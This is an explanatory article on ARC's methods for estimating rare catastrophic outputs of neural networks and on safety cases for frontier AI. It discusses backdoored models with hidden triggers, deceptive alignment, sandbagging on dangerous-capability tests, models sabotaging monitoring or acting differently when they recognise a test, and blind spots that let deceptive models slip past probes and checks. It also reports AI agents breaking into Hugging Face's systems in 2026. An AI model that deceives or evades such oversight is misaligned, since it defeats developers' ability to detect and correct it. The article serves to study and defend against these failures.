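With no explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The first clue is that the final gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits.

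The second clue is the arrangement of the NOT gates. There are 15 pairs of corresponding positions in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. This pattern takes 15 bits to describe and barely improves the total. It implies that the results of the two halves have a correlation of −0.125. The final OR gate outputs FALSE only if both halves do, so the correlation lowers the chance of a FALSE output from 25% to about 21.9%.

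The third clue is that every AND gate in the top half corresponds to an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. Stating this takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is then the exact negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

| Structure pointed out so far | Bits to explain | Bits left over | Total |
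|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC can tell that 23 bits is about the best possible because it knows how the circuit was designed. The designer picked the top half at random, negated a copy of it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. When the total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced a behaviour, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. In a trained network, most of that selection happens during training.

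The 23-bit explanation happens to be a proof, but ARC does not expect good explanations to be proofs in general. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input until the output looks random, the best available explanation would treat the output as random.

ARC has since moved away from this measure. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, said in the talk *Low probability estimation* that it had always been confusing to explain why a useful explanation had to meet these particular criteria. ARC now judges an explanation by how well an algorithm can use it to predict a network's behaviour.

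### The matching sampling principle

The new standard is random sampling. Suppose a network and a catastrophe detector together form a function M, with weights θ, that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The average of M over all inputs x is the probability of a catastrophe. Averaging M over N random inputs estimates this probability with an expected squared error of Var(M)/N.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an algorithm G can do at least as well by reasoning about the network's structure. G receives the weights θ and a string of *advice* π, which describes structure in the network and is at most about as long as θ. G may take about as long as N runs of the network. The conjecture requires

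$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,N)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr]$$

The extra input c, called the context, prevents the advice from just stating the answer, which it could do if G had to answer only one question. The advice is fixed before a random context determines which average G must estimate. The advice is too short to list the answers for all contexts, so it has to contain something more general about the network.

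Only G has to process the advice, so people do not need to understand it. ARC expects the advice to be as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible. Most interpretability researchers, by contrast, look for partial explanations that people can follow.

G must also be *mechanistic*, a term that ARC has not managed to define formally. The working rule is that G must not extrapolate from observed behaviour to unobserved behaviour. Suppose the advice suggests an average output of 0, but G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern counts only the inputs it checked and returns 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits. That estimate is far too low if the network always outputs 1, but ARC believes that a short explanation would then exist, and G could use it as advice. Under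 the same rule, a model's good behaviour in tests does not count as evidence that it will behave well in future.

ARC believes the conjecture because it thinks any discrepancy too large for chance must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that several gates share inputs, and the advice could include this fact. Another is that only the first ten bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice would then list the ten bits, and G would run the 1,024 cases.

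The potential gain is much larger for rare events. ARC gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if an output meets three conditions, each of which one input in a million satisfies. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$$

Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, or roughly 32,000 years at a million runs per second. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs in total, but multiplying them assumes that the conditions are independent. If every input that met one condition also met the other two, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, and the three separate measurements would not reveal the error.

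Hilton's talk applies the idea to a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to write newspaper articles from 2032 that fooled a capable model. But they could randomise the details they don't know, such as the president's name, so that a tiny fraction of the articles happened to be convincing. Sampling would almost certainly miss those articles. An estimator might instead find three neurons that each respond to one detail and that together trigger harmful behaviour. It could then estimate the probability that all three are active at once, without needing an article that activates them all.

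### Rare outputs of small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) develops four methods for estimating such probabilities and compares them with naive sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. A "catastrophe" occurred when the model's most probable next token was an arbitrary target token. Prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or random English words, with every token drawn independently.

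The researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They then chose 256 targets per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution q that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution and t is the target token, then

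$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. A prompt that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p therefore counts as only a thousandth of a hit. The simpler version adjusts the probability of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through the space of prompts, changing one token at a time, and can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

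The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which does not need a single prompt that produces the target. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, works as follows:

1. Run n random prompts and record the activations just before the model's final matrix.
2. Split each activation vector into two parts, a and b, chosen so that they are uncorrelated across the n prompts.
3. Presume that the parts are independent, and combine every a with every b to get n² synthetic activation vectors.
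4. Calculate the share of these vectors for which the final matrix gives the target token the highest score.

The 65,536 real prompts yield about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, enough to detect a probability of one in a billion. Sorting the *a* parts first avoids checking every combination. The fourth method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than naive sampling. The simpler form of importance sampling did better on small models and the random walk did better on larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. Searching for examples worked better than extrapolating from the models' internals, although the extrapolation used only the last layer.

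The scoring was generous to every method. Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's raw estimates with a formula that they fitted to the true probabilities of other targets from the same distribution. Nobody would have such probabilities for a real catastrophe. The score itself suits safety work, because it penalises underestimates more heavily. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is

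$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

which is about 6.7 if the estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 if it is ten times too high.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a weakness in quadratic logit decomposition: uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b is a². Their correlation is zero, but a determines b. Recombining values of a and b would create pairs that never occur, such as a = 0 with b = 1, and the estimate could be badly wrong.

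Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation promising, because searching for examples can be hopeless. They imagine a model that outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash (SHA-256) of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would give an estimated probability of zero. Treating the hash as random immediately gives 2⁻²⁵⁶. A trigger for bad behaviour could be as hard to find if it depended on a similar function.

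These experiments are still far from measuring real harm. Developers could easily filter out a single dangerous token, but the behaviour they worry about involves long outputs or actions in the world. In his 2025 talk, Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown that the matching sampling principle holds for realistic transformers.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies MLPs without attention. The weights are random, and the goal is to estimate the network's average output over standard Gaussian inputs.

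The method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The steps are:

1. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
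2. At each weight matrix, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones with an exact formula.
3. At each nonlinear step, approximate the function with a polynomial that fits well where the neuron's inputs usually lie. Use it to calculate the new cumulants, and drop most of those above a chosen order K.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and return the first-order cumulants as the estimate.

The first layer shows why no samples are necessary. A neuron there adds up Gaussian inputs, so its own input z is also Gaussian. If its weights are w₁ to wₙ, then z has an average of 0 and a standard deviation σ of √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). After the ReLU, the neuron's average output is

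$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer exactly Gaussian and neurons that share inputs become correlated. The higher cumulants measure both effects.

Dropping all the high-order terms did not work, because terms in which the same neuron appears more than once stay large however wide the network is. The method has to treat those terms more precisely. When it does, the mean squared error keeps shrinking as the width n grows, in proportion to 1/nᴷ, instead of levelling off.

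The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, the best version takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, though the experiments mostly use ReLU. The guarantee also covers only the average error over random draws of the weights, whereas a compact proof would bound the error for a particular network.

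At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The researchers conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a wider network could have more layers with the same error. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

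The results for rare events bear most directly on safety. The researchers replaced the final ReLU with a test for whether a neuron's input exceeded 3 and estimated how often this happened. Their method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, too few to estimate probabilities below about one in 5,700 well. The method's error stayed under 30% for probabilities down to around two in a million, and it beat every alternative they tried down to around two in 100 million.

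Developers might eventually use such estimates in training. Ordinary training cannot correct a rare failure that never appears in the training samples, but training could minimise an estimate that includes the failure. As a first test, the researchers trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimising an estimate of the difference between them. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less accurate as the small network's weights stopped being random.

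ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to averages of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x)\cdots F(c_k,x)\bigr]$$

where c₁ to c_k are random. One example is the probability that all k neurons in a one-layer network are active at once. Each is active half the time, so independence would give 2⁻ᵏ, but the neurons share inputs. The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. It keeps the information most likely to affect the final average, which it can judge because it knows the distribution of the factors still to come.

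This method roughly matches or beats sampling on the neuron problem and on estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. It falls further behind on the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant but much harder to compute. None of these problems involves anything learned, so none requires advice.

### From random to trained networks

ARC's results are for untrained networks, and nobody needs a safety certificate for those. ARC compares the results to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out with random weights. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the estimate after each step of training.

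Training can make particular high-order relations between neurons important, but cumulant propagation would drop them. Advice could specify which ones the estimator should keep. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the full plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC would watch training to detect structure as it enters the weights and turn that structure into advice. An estimator would use the advice and a description of the inputs to calculate the probability of catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that probability.

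One candidate for the advice is a distribution of structured weights from which the trained weights look like a random draw. Methods for random networks might then apply to trained ones. Such a distribution would also compress the weights, because a short description would account for most of their structure. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a model might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the relevant structure would be in the scrambled result.

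ARC's most advanced attempt at a trained network deals with a network that has one very wide hidden layer and in which training changes only the second set of weights. In 2025, ARC knew how to obtain suitable advice for this case but had only partly worked out how to calculate an estimate from it. Winer concedes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

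### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan also assumes that suitable advice exists. ARC bases this belief on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input.

Consider a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of them has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly

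$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^{n}}$$

Even for n = 5, this probability is less than one in ten trillion. It would be an outrageous coincidence for a circuit to have this property unless something about its structure explained it.

ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes in a circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The 1% allowance lets the program accept some circuits that lack the property. If it never did, the advice would amount to a short proof that the circuit has the property.

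The principle covers only coincidences that are too numerous or too unlikely to be due to chance. As Hilton explains, there are about 1,000 statements that take ten bits to specify. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no particular reason. He also says that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if random circuits often had the property.

There is little direct evidence for or against the conjecture. ARC has experimented with small circuits built to have the property, and Neyman reports that the circuits' structure made it obvious why they had it. That is encouraging, but structure is easier to see in small circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

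In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. Using a physics-style approximation, they find that very wide random networks behave like random functions if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. ReLU fails this condition because its average is positive. The required width may grow exponentially. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

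### Structure that nobody has found

The most obvious objection to a mechanistic estimate is that it may be low only because nobody has found the dangerous structure. Searching the finished weights more thoroughly may not help. Most cryptographers believe a program can be disguised so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone disguised a model's weights this way, no practical analysis of them could find a hidden trigger.

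ARC proposes watching the training process, where the structure would be visible as it formed. The advice would include whatever the model learned. If the model later made a harmful plan using a scientific fact unknown to people, the estimator would have the same fact available. A developer would therefore have to prepare for certification before training began.

An outsider would also have trouble checking the result, because ARC does not require the estimator to be able to verify its advice. In ARC's hypothetical example, a training process tries many random sets of weights and keeps one that, by chance, causes far more catastrophes than its structure would suggest. An algorithm that watched the process could report that the weights were unlucky but could not give a short demonstration of this. Making advice verifiable would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the number of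 weights, which ARC does not expect to be practical.

By definition, someone other than the author must be able to check the evidence in a safety certificate. For a mechanistic estimate, that might mean repeating the training and the search for advice from the same data and random seed. Anyone can check a proof by running a proof checker, without trusting the proof's source. Giving up proof therefore means losing this kind of check as well as the certainty of a bound.

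### Finding the advice

ARC itself refers readers to a critique by a former employee. David Matolcsi worked there for a little over a year and explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. One of his posts concerns how to find explanations. ARC had earlier identified this step as the natural candidate for its main technical risk, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*

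The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes an objection about what an explanation should cover. A network has limited capacity, and training directs that capacity to whatever improves performance. An explanation also has limited space, but it would have to use some of it to describe any scheming by the model (plans to deceive its developers), even though this doesn't help explain why the model performs well. It would also have to leave out countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance. It is unclear what training signal could make an explanation include the scheming but omit those details.

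ARC hopes to avoid a separate search by building the explanation in parallel with the model. It conjectures that, for any training process, an explaining process using about as much compute could produce adequate advice. Training would then take about twice as much compute, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. But even if the explaining process had access to every change to the weights, it would still have to identify which changes mattered. The capacity objection will remain strong until ARC can do this for some trained network, even a very small one.

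### Inputs without a formula

ARC's calculations so far begin with a distribution that has a formula, such as a Gaussian. The requests that people send to a chatbot have no such formula, and developers have only a large collection of examples.

One solution is to use a generative model that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. The generator and the model under test would together form one larger function whose only inputs are random numbers. But for a chatbot, the generator would probably be another trained language model, and the estimator would need advice about that model too.

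Winer suggests learning the input distribution from examples. This relaxes the rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones, but only for inputs from the outside world. Training may have shaped a model to look safe, but ordinary user requests are not designed to mislead a tester unless someone has tampered with the data.

For example, suppose that inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, and that a model fails whenever the input exceeds 4. If the true average is 0, the failure rate is about 32 in a million. A hundred examples would typically determine the average to within 0.1, which puts the failure rate between about 21 and 48 in a million. Finding even one failure by testing would typically take tens of thousands of examples. But the calculation assumes that the distribution is still Gaussian far beyond any of the hundred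 examples. Jones and colleagues have to make a similar assumption about the tail when they forecast rare failures.

Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on this problem, though he now sees it as a series of well-defined technical questions. Real deployments add complications, because a model's outputs become part of its later inputs and it may run other programs. When an audience member raised this after Hilton's talk, Hilton agreed that a complete method would have to handle all of it, including the Python interpreter that a model calls, and that this sounded "scarily ambitious".

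## The case for mechanistic evidence as one part of a safety case

Developers are already deciding whether to train and release models, without waiting for a method as complete as the one Hilton describes. They have test results, monitoring records and partial findings about a model's internals, none of which guarantees much alone. A safety case combines such material into a single argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A mechanistic finding is useful there if it strengthens one step of the argument, even if it can't certify the model's behaviour.

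### Claim, argument, evidence and doubts

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems followed, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Clymer and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how the method could apply to advanced AI. They define a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) say developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

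The author of a safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the stated doubts record what could still make the claim false. An invented example shows how a mechanistic finding could fit in:

- **Claim:** The model did not deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.
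- **Evidence:** A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations, found no sign of deception during the test.
- **Argument:** The probe detected deception in other models that researchers had trained to do badly on purpose, and this model is similar to them.
- **Doubt:** Deception that arises by itself may look different inside the network from deception that researchers trained.

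The probe's reading says little without the argument, because a probe that never detects anything would give the same reading.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases that used this notation. Feakins and colleagues draw such a tree for a frontier model. The top goal is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. Below it are two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' goals) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each hazard has controls for development, deployment and the period after release, with evidence under each control.

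A safety case can include certificates as evidence, such as a statistical bound on harmful replies or the erase-and-check guarantee for a filter. But its top claim is about harm in the world, and an assessor has to judge whether the supporting claims cover every way that harm could happen, because no checker can confirm this.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Their main complaint is that researchers usually build the case after development, by testing a finished model and finding nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, base their confidence in a plane's safety on decisions they made throughout its design as well as on successful test flights.

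Safety engineers list a system's hazards before development begins and keep managing them until the system is retired. They try to eliminate each hazard. If they can't, they make it less likely or less severe, record the risk that remains, and name someone responsible for accepting it. British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop reducing a risk only when further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the improvement.

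Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it threatens harm on that scale. They also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made.

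A scan of a finished model's features is the kind of late evidence they criticise. Interpretability would fit their method better if developers used it throughout training and changed course when something worrying appeared. They accept a qualitative understanding of a model's internals as one way to assess risk, and they expect formal methods to struggle with such complex networks.

However, a better-structured safety case does not make its evidence stronger. Feakins and colleagues cite the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment as an example of risk reduction, but the model's awareness of being tested may explain part of the improvement. Placing the result under a goal in a safety case's tree would not remove this weakness.

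### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of arguments that a developer might make for the safety of a future model. In the sketches, the developer cannot rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe or sabotage the tests and monitoring meant to prevent one. Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible and aimed instead for a clear argument that others could check. All the evidence in the sketches is imaginary, and Anthropic said that none of the arguments fully succeeded.

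In one safety case sketch based on interpretability, developers train sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model. They list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and harmful plans, and use a weaker, trusted model to help find the matching features. People then pick out the features of high concern, which should rarely be active in harmless situations.

The developers validate these features with *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The table lists the four main steps.

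| What interpretability was to show | Planned evidence | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out sabotage without activating a feature of high concern. | In three model organisms, such features are active in every act of sabotage and inactive in harmless situations. Switching them off prevents the sabotage. | Harmful reasoning always activates features that researchers have found, and real misalignment resembles the model organisms. |
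| The model does not change its behaviour when it takes a situation to be a test. | Researchers tell the model that it is in a test, or in real use without monitoring. They strengthen features linked to treating a statement as true, then compare the results. | Strengthening the features changes what the model treats as true and little else. |
| The autoencoders have not missed an important feature. | Researchers measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, and train the autoencoders on enough data to learn anything that common. | Misalignment that arises naturally needs at least as many examples as a deliberate backdoor. |
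| The whole procedure catches misaligned models. | One team builds misaligned models and another catches all of them. | The first team's models are varied and realistic enough. |

The third step depends on simple arithmetic. If a backdoor takes b training examples and an autoencoder must see r examples to learn the corresponding feature, then the autoencoder needs at least a fraction

$$f = \frac{r}{b}$$

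of the training data. For example, if b is 1,000 and r is 100, a tenth of the data should contain about 100 examples of the backdoor. If b is only 50, even all the data would not be enough. Anthropic acknowledged that the real numbers might make this step impractical.

The sketch requires only that the features work as detectors in the experiments, not that they correctly describe the model's computation. This makes the case easier to build, but Anthropic conceded that whether the method works probably depends on how well the features describe the model's reasoning. Researchers also don't know whether the features would remain stable over a long conversation.

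Anthropic listed several other gaps. A feature for harmful intent might be active whenever the model writes about Voldemort, so developers may be unable to tell fiction from a real plan. The danger may lie in how features combine within a circuit rather than in any one feature. Labeling the subtlest features might require a model too capable to trust without its own safety case. Strengthening a feature could produce such unusual activations that the model behaves abnormally.

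The validation would be weak even if every experiment succeeded. Suppose that the three model organisms were a random sample of all misaligned models. Catching all three would give a 95% upper limit on the miss rate of

$$1-0.05^{1/3}\approx 63\%$$

The models built to be misaligned are not a random sample, because researchers choose which kinds of misalignment to build. The contest between the two teams would supply more cases, but Anthropic did not know how to score it. If the first team wins one round, and the second team then improves its procedure and wins every later round, it is unclear whether the procedure has passed, because the second team may only have adapted to its opponents' style.

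### What developers do now

Anthropic first attempted a complete safety case in 2025, in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The company had promised that for models above a future capability threshold, it would identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report with nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. The usual division into arguments from capability, alignment and control proved inadequate for current models.

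Anthropic has also tried something similar to the second step of its sketch. When it studied whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised evaluations, it used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple steering worked better than complex methods. In this case, interpretability helped researchers judge how far to trust a behavioural test, which is a more modest goal than showing that the model is safe.

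OpenAI turned to safety cases after July 2026, when AI agents it was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

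The most detailed requirements concern who may challenge the argument. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, lists them:

- The documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.
- Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws and gives a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team must respond.
- Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
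- Auditors get enough access to verify the argument.
- If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect.

These rules partly answer the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late, since they apply during training, but The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that they do not cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the list but doubted that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried that the approach relies on listing risks. A dissenter from another team may notice a missing risk, but is likely to share many of the company's assumptions.

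OpenAI also uses evidence from inside the model in its monitoring. Help Net Security reported in August 2026 (*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*) that classifiers read the activations at every token and refer possible problems to automated investigators. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had made safety cases part of its process and relied on several layers of protection so that no single one had to be perfect.

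On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first assessments it described as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will place researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals and help monitor training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but outsiders will have less to check than a certificate would require.

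Apollo Research's assignment is closer to a test of a safety case, because it covers four explicit claims: training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, models do not subvert them even under strong tests, models have not tried to do so in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

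OpenAI's leaders have since proposed making something similar a common standard. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

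### Nanda's argument for a portfolio

The best-known argument for giving interpretability a limited role is Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, predicts that current research approaches will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether or not they use interpretability. He still considers interpretability worth the investment as one layer of defence among several.

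Nanda argues that interpretability will fall short because its methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to compare their explanations with, and they cannot easily prove that deception is absent. A search that finds no deceptive circuit may have missed one, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. But he also expects sufficiently intelligent systems to get around purely behavioural tests. He thinks people who see interpretability as the only reliable route often hold behavioural methods to a standard of rigour that they do not apply to interpretability.

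An unreliable check can still be worth having. Suppose that developers think there is a 5% chance that a model is deceptive, and that a check misses 10% of deceptive models but never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance of deception falls to

$$\frac{0.05\times0.1}{0.05\times0.1+0.95}\approx 0.5\%$$

That is a tenfold improvement, though far from a guarantee. The calculation needs a known miss rate, but researchers can only estimate it from model organisms because they have no confirmed cases of natural deception to test on.

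Nanda's team has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to using methods it can validate on current models. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he considers simple and boring but effective. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability, as opposed to the ambitious kind, which seeks complete mechanistic understanding.

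### Replies from the ambitious side

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a reason to want more from interpretability than a useful layer. Developers can now discover a jailbreak only by trying prompts until one works. Amodei argues that if they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. But claiming that all jailbreaks are blocked means claiming that none remains, and Nanda thinks interpretability will struggle to support claims of that kind.

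A reply in the discussion of Nanda's post proposes a way to avoid having to prove that deception is absent. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run their explanation instead of the model and leave out the remaining 0.1%, where a deceptive circuit might be. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly propose replacing a network with a program, but they also require a proof about the program.

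Nanda answered that the understood part might not be safe either. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information in the exact values of its activations, and its features may not mean quite what their labels suggest. He also worried about what might emerge when many individually understandable pieces are combined. His main objection, though, was that this level of understanding might be unachievable, and he agreed that it could plausibly help if achieved. Another participant estimated that existing explanations account for no more than about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that they address.

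The reply is a good reason to pursue complete understanding, but it does not help a developer who has to decide about a model this year. If the developer replaced the model with an explanation that covers half of a few small parts, almost nothing would work.

A safety case is meant to persuade other people, and participants also disagreed about whether internal evidence could do that. One doubted that non-behavioural methods could convince outsiders that a model was deceptive. Another suggested that finding a model reasoning about complex bioengineering while it wrote a cake recipe would be persuasive. Such a finding could convince people that something was wrong, but a safety case usually has to show that a model is safe, and finding no strange concepts while the model wrote a recipe would convince few people of that.

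### When layers fail together

How much protection several layers give depends on whether they miss the same failures. Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of dangerous models. The probability that both miss one is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses})$$

If the checks fail independently, this is 10% × 10%, or 1%. But if B misses every model that A misses, the second factor is 100% and the result is 10%, no better than one check alone. Intermediate cases depend on the correlation ρ between the misses. If each check misses a fraction m, then

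$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

Adding more checks may not solve the problem. Suppose that each check misses 10% of dangerous models, that 5% of dangerous models are of a kind no check can detect, and that the checks fail independently on the rest.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a 5% shared blind spot | Missed by all, if they always fail together |
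|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |

With the shared blind spot, the third check catches almost none of the models that the first two miss. Someone who assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the share of missed models by a factor of about 50.

Mechanistic and behavioural evidence are likely to share blind spots. If researchers develop a probe and a behavioural test on the same model organisms, both may miss any kind of misalignment that nobody thought to build into them. If one language model labels the features and grades the test transcripts, the same error can affect both results.

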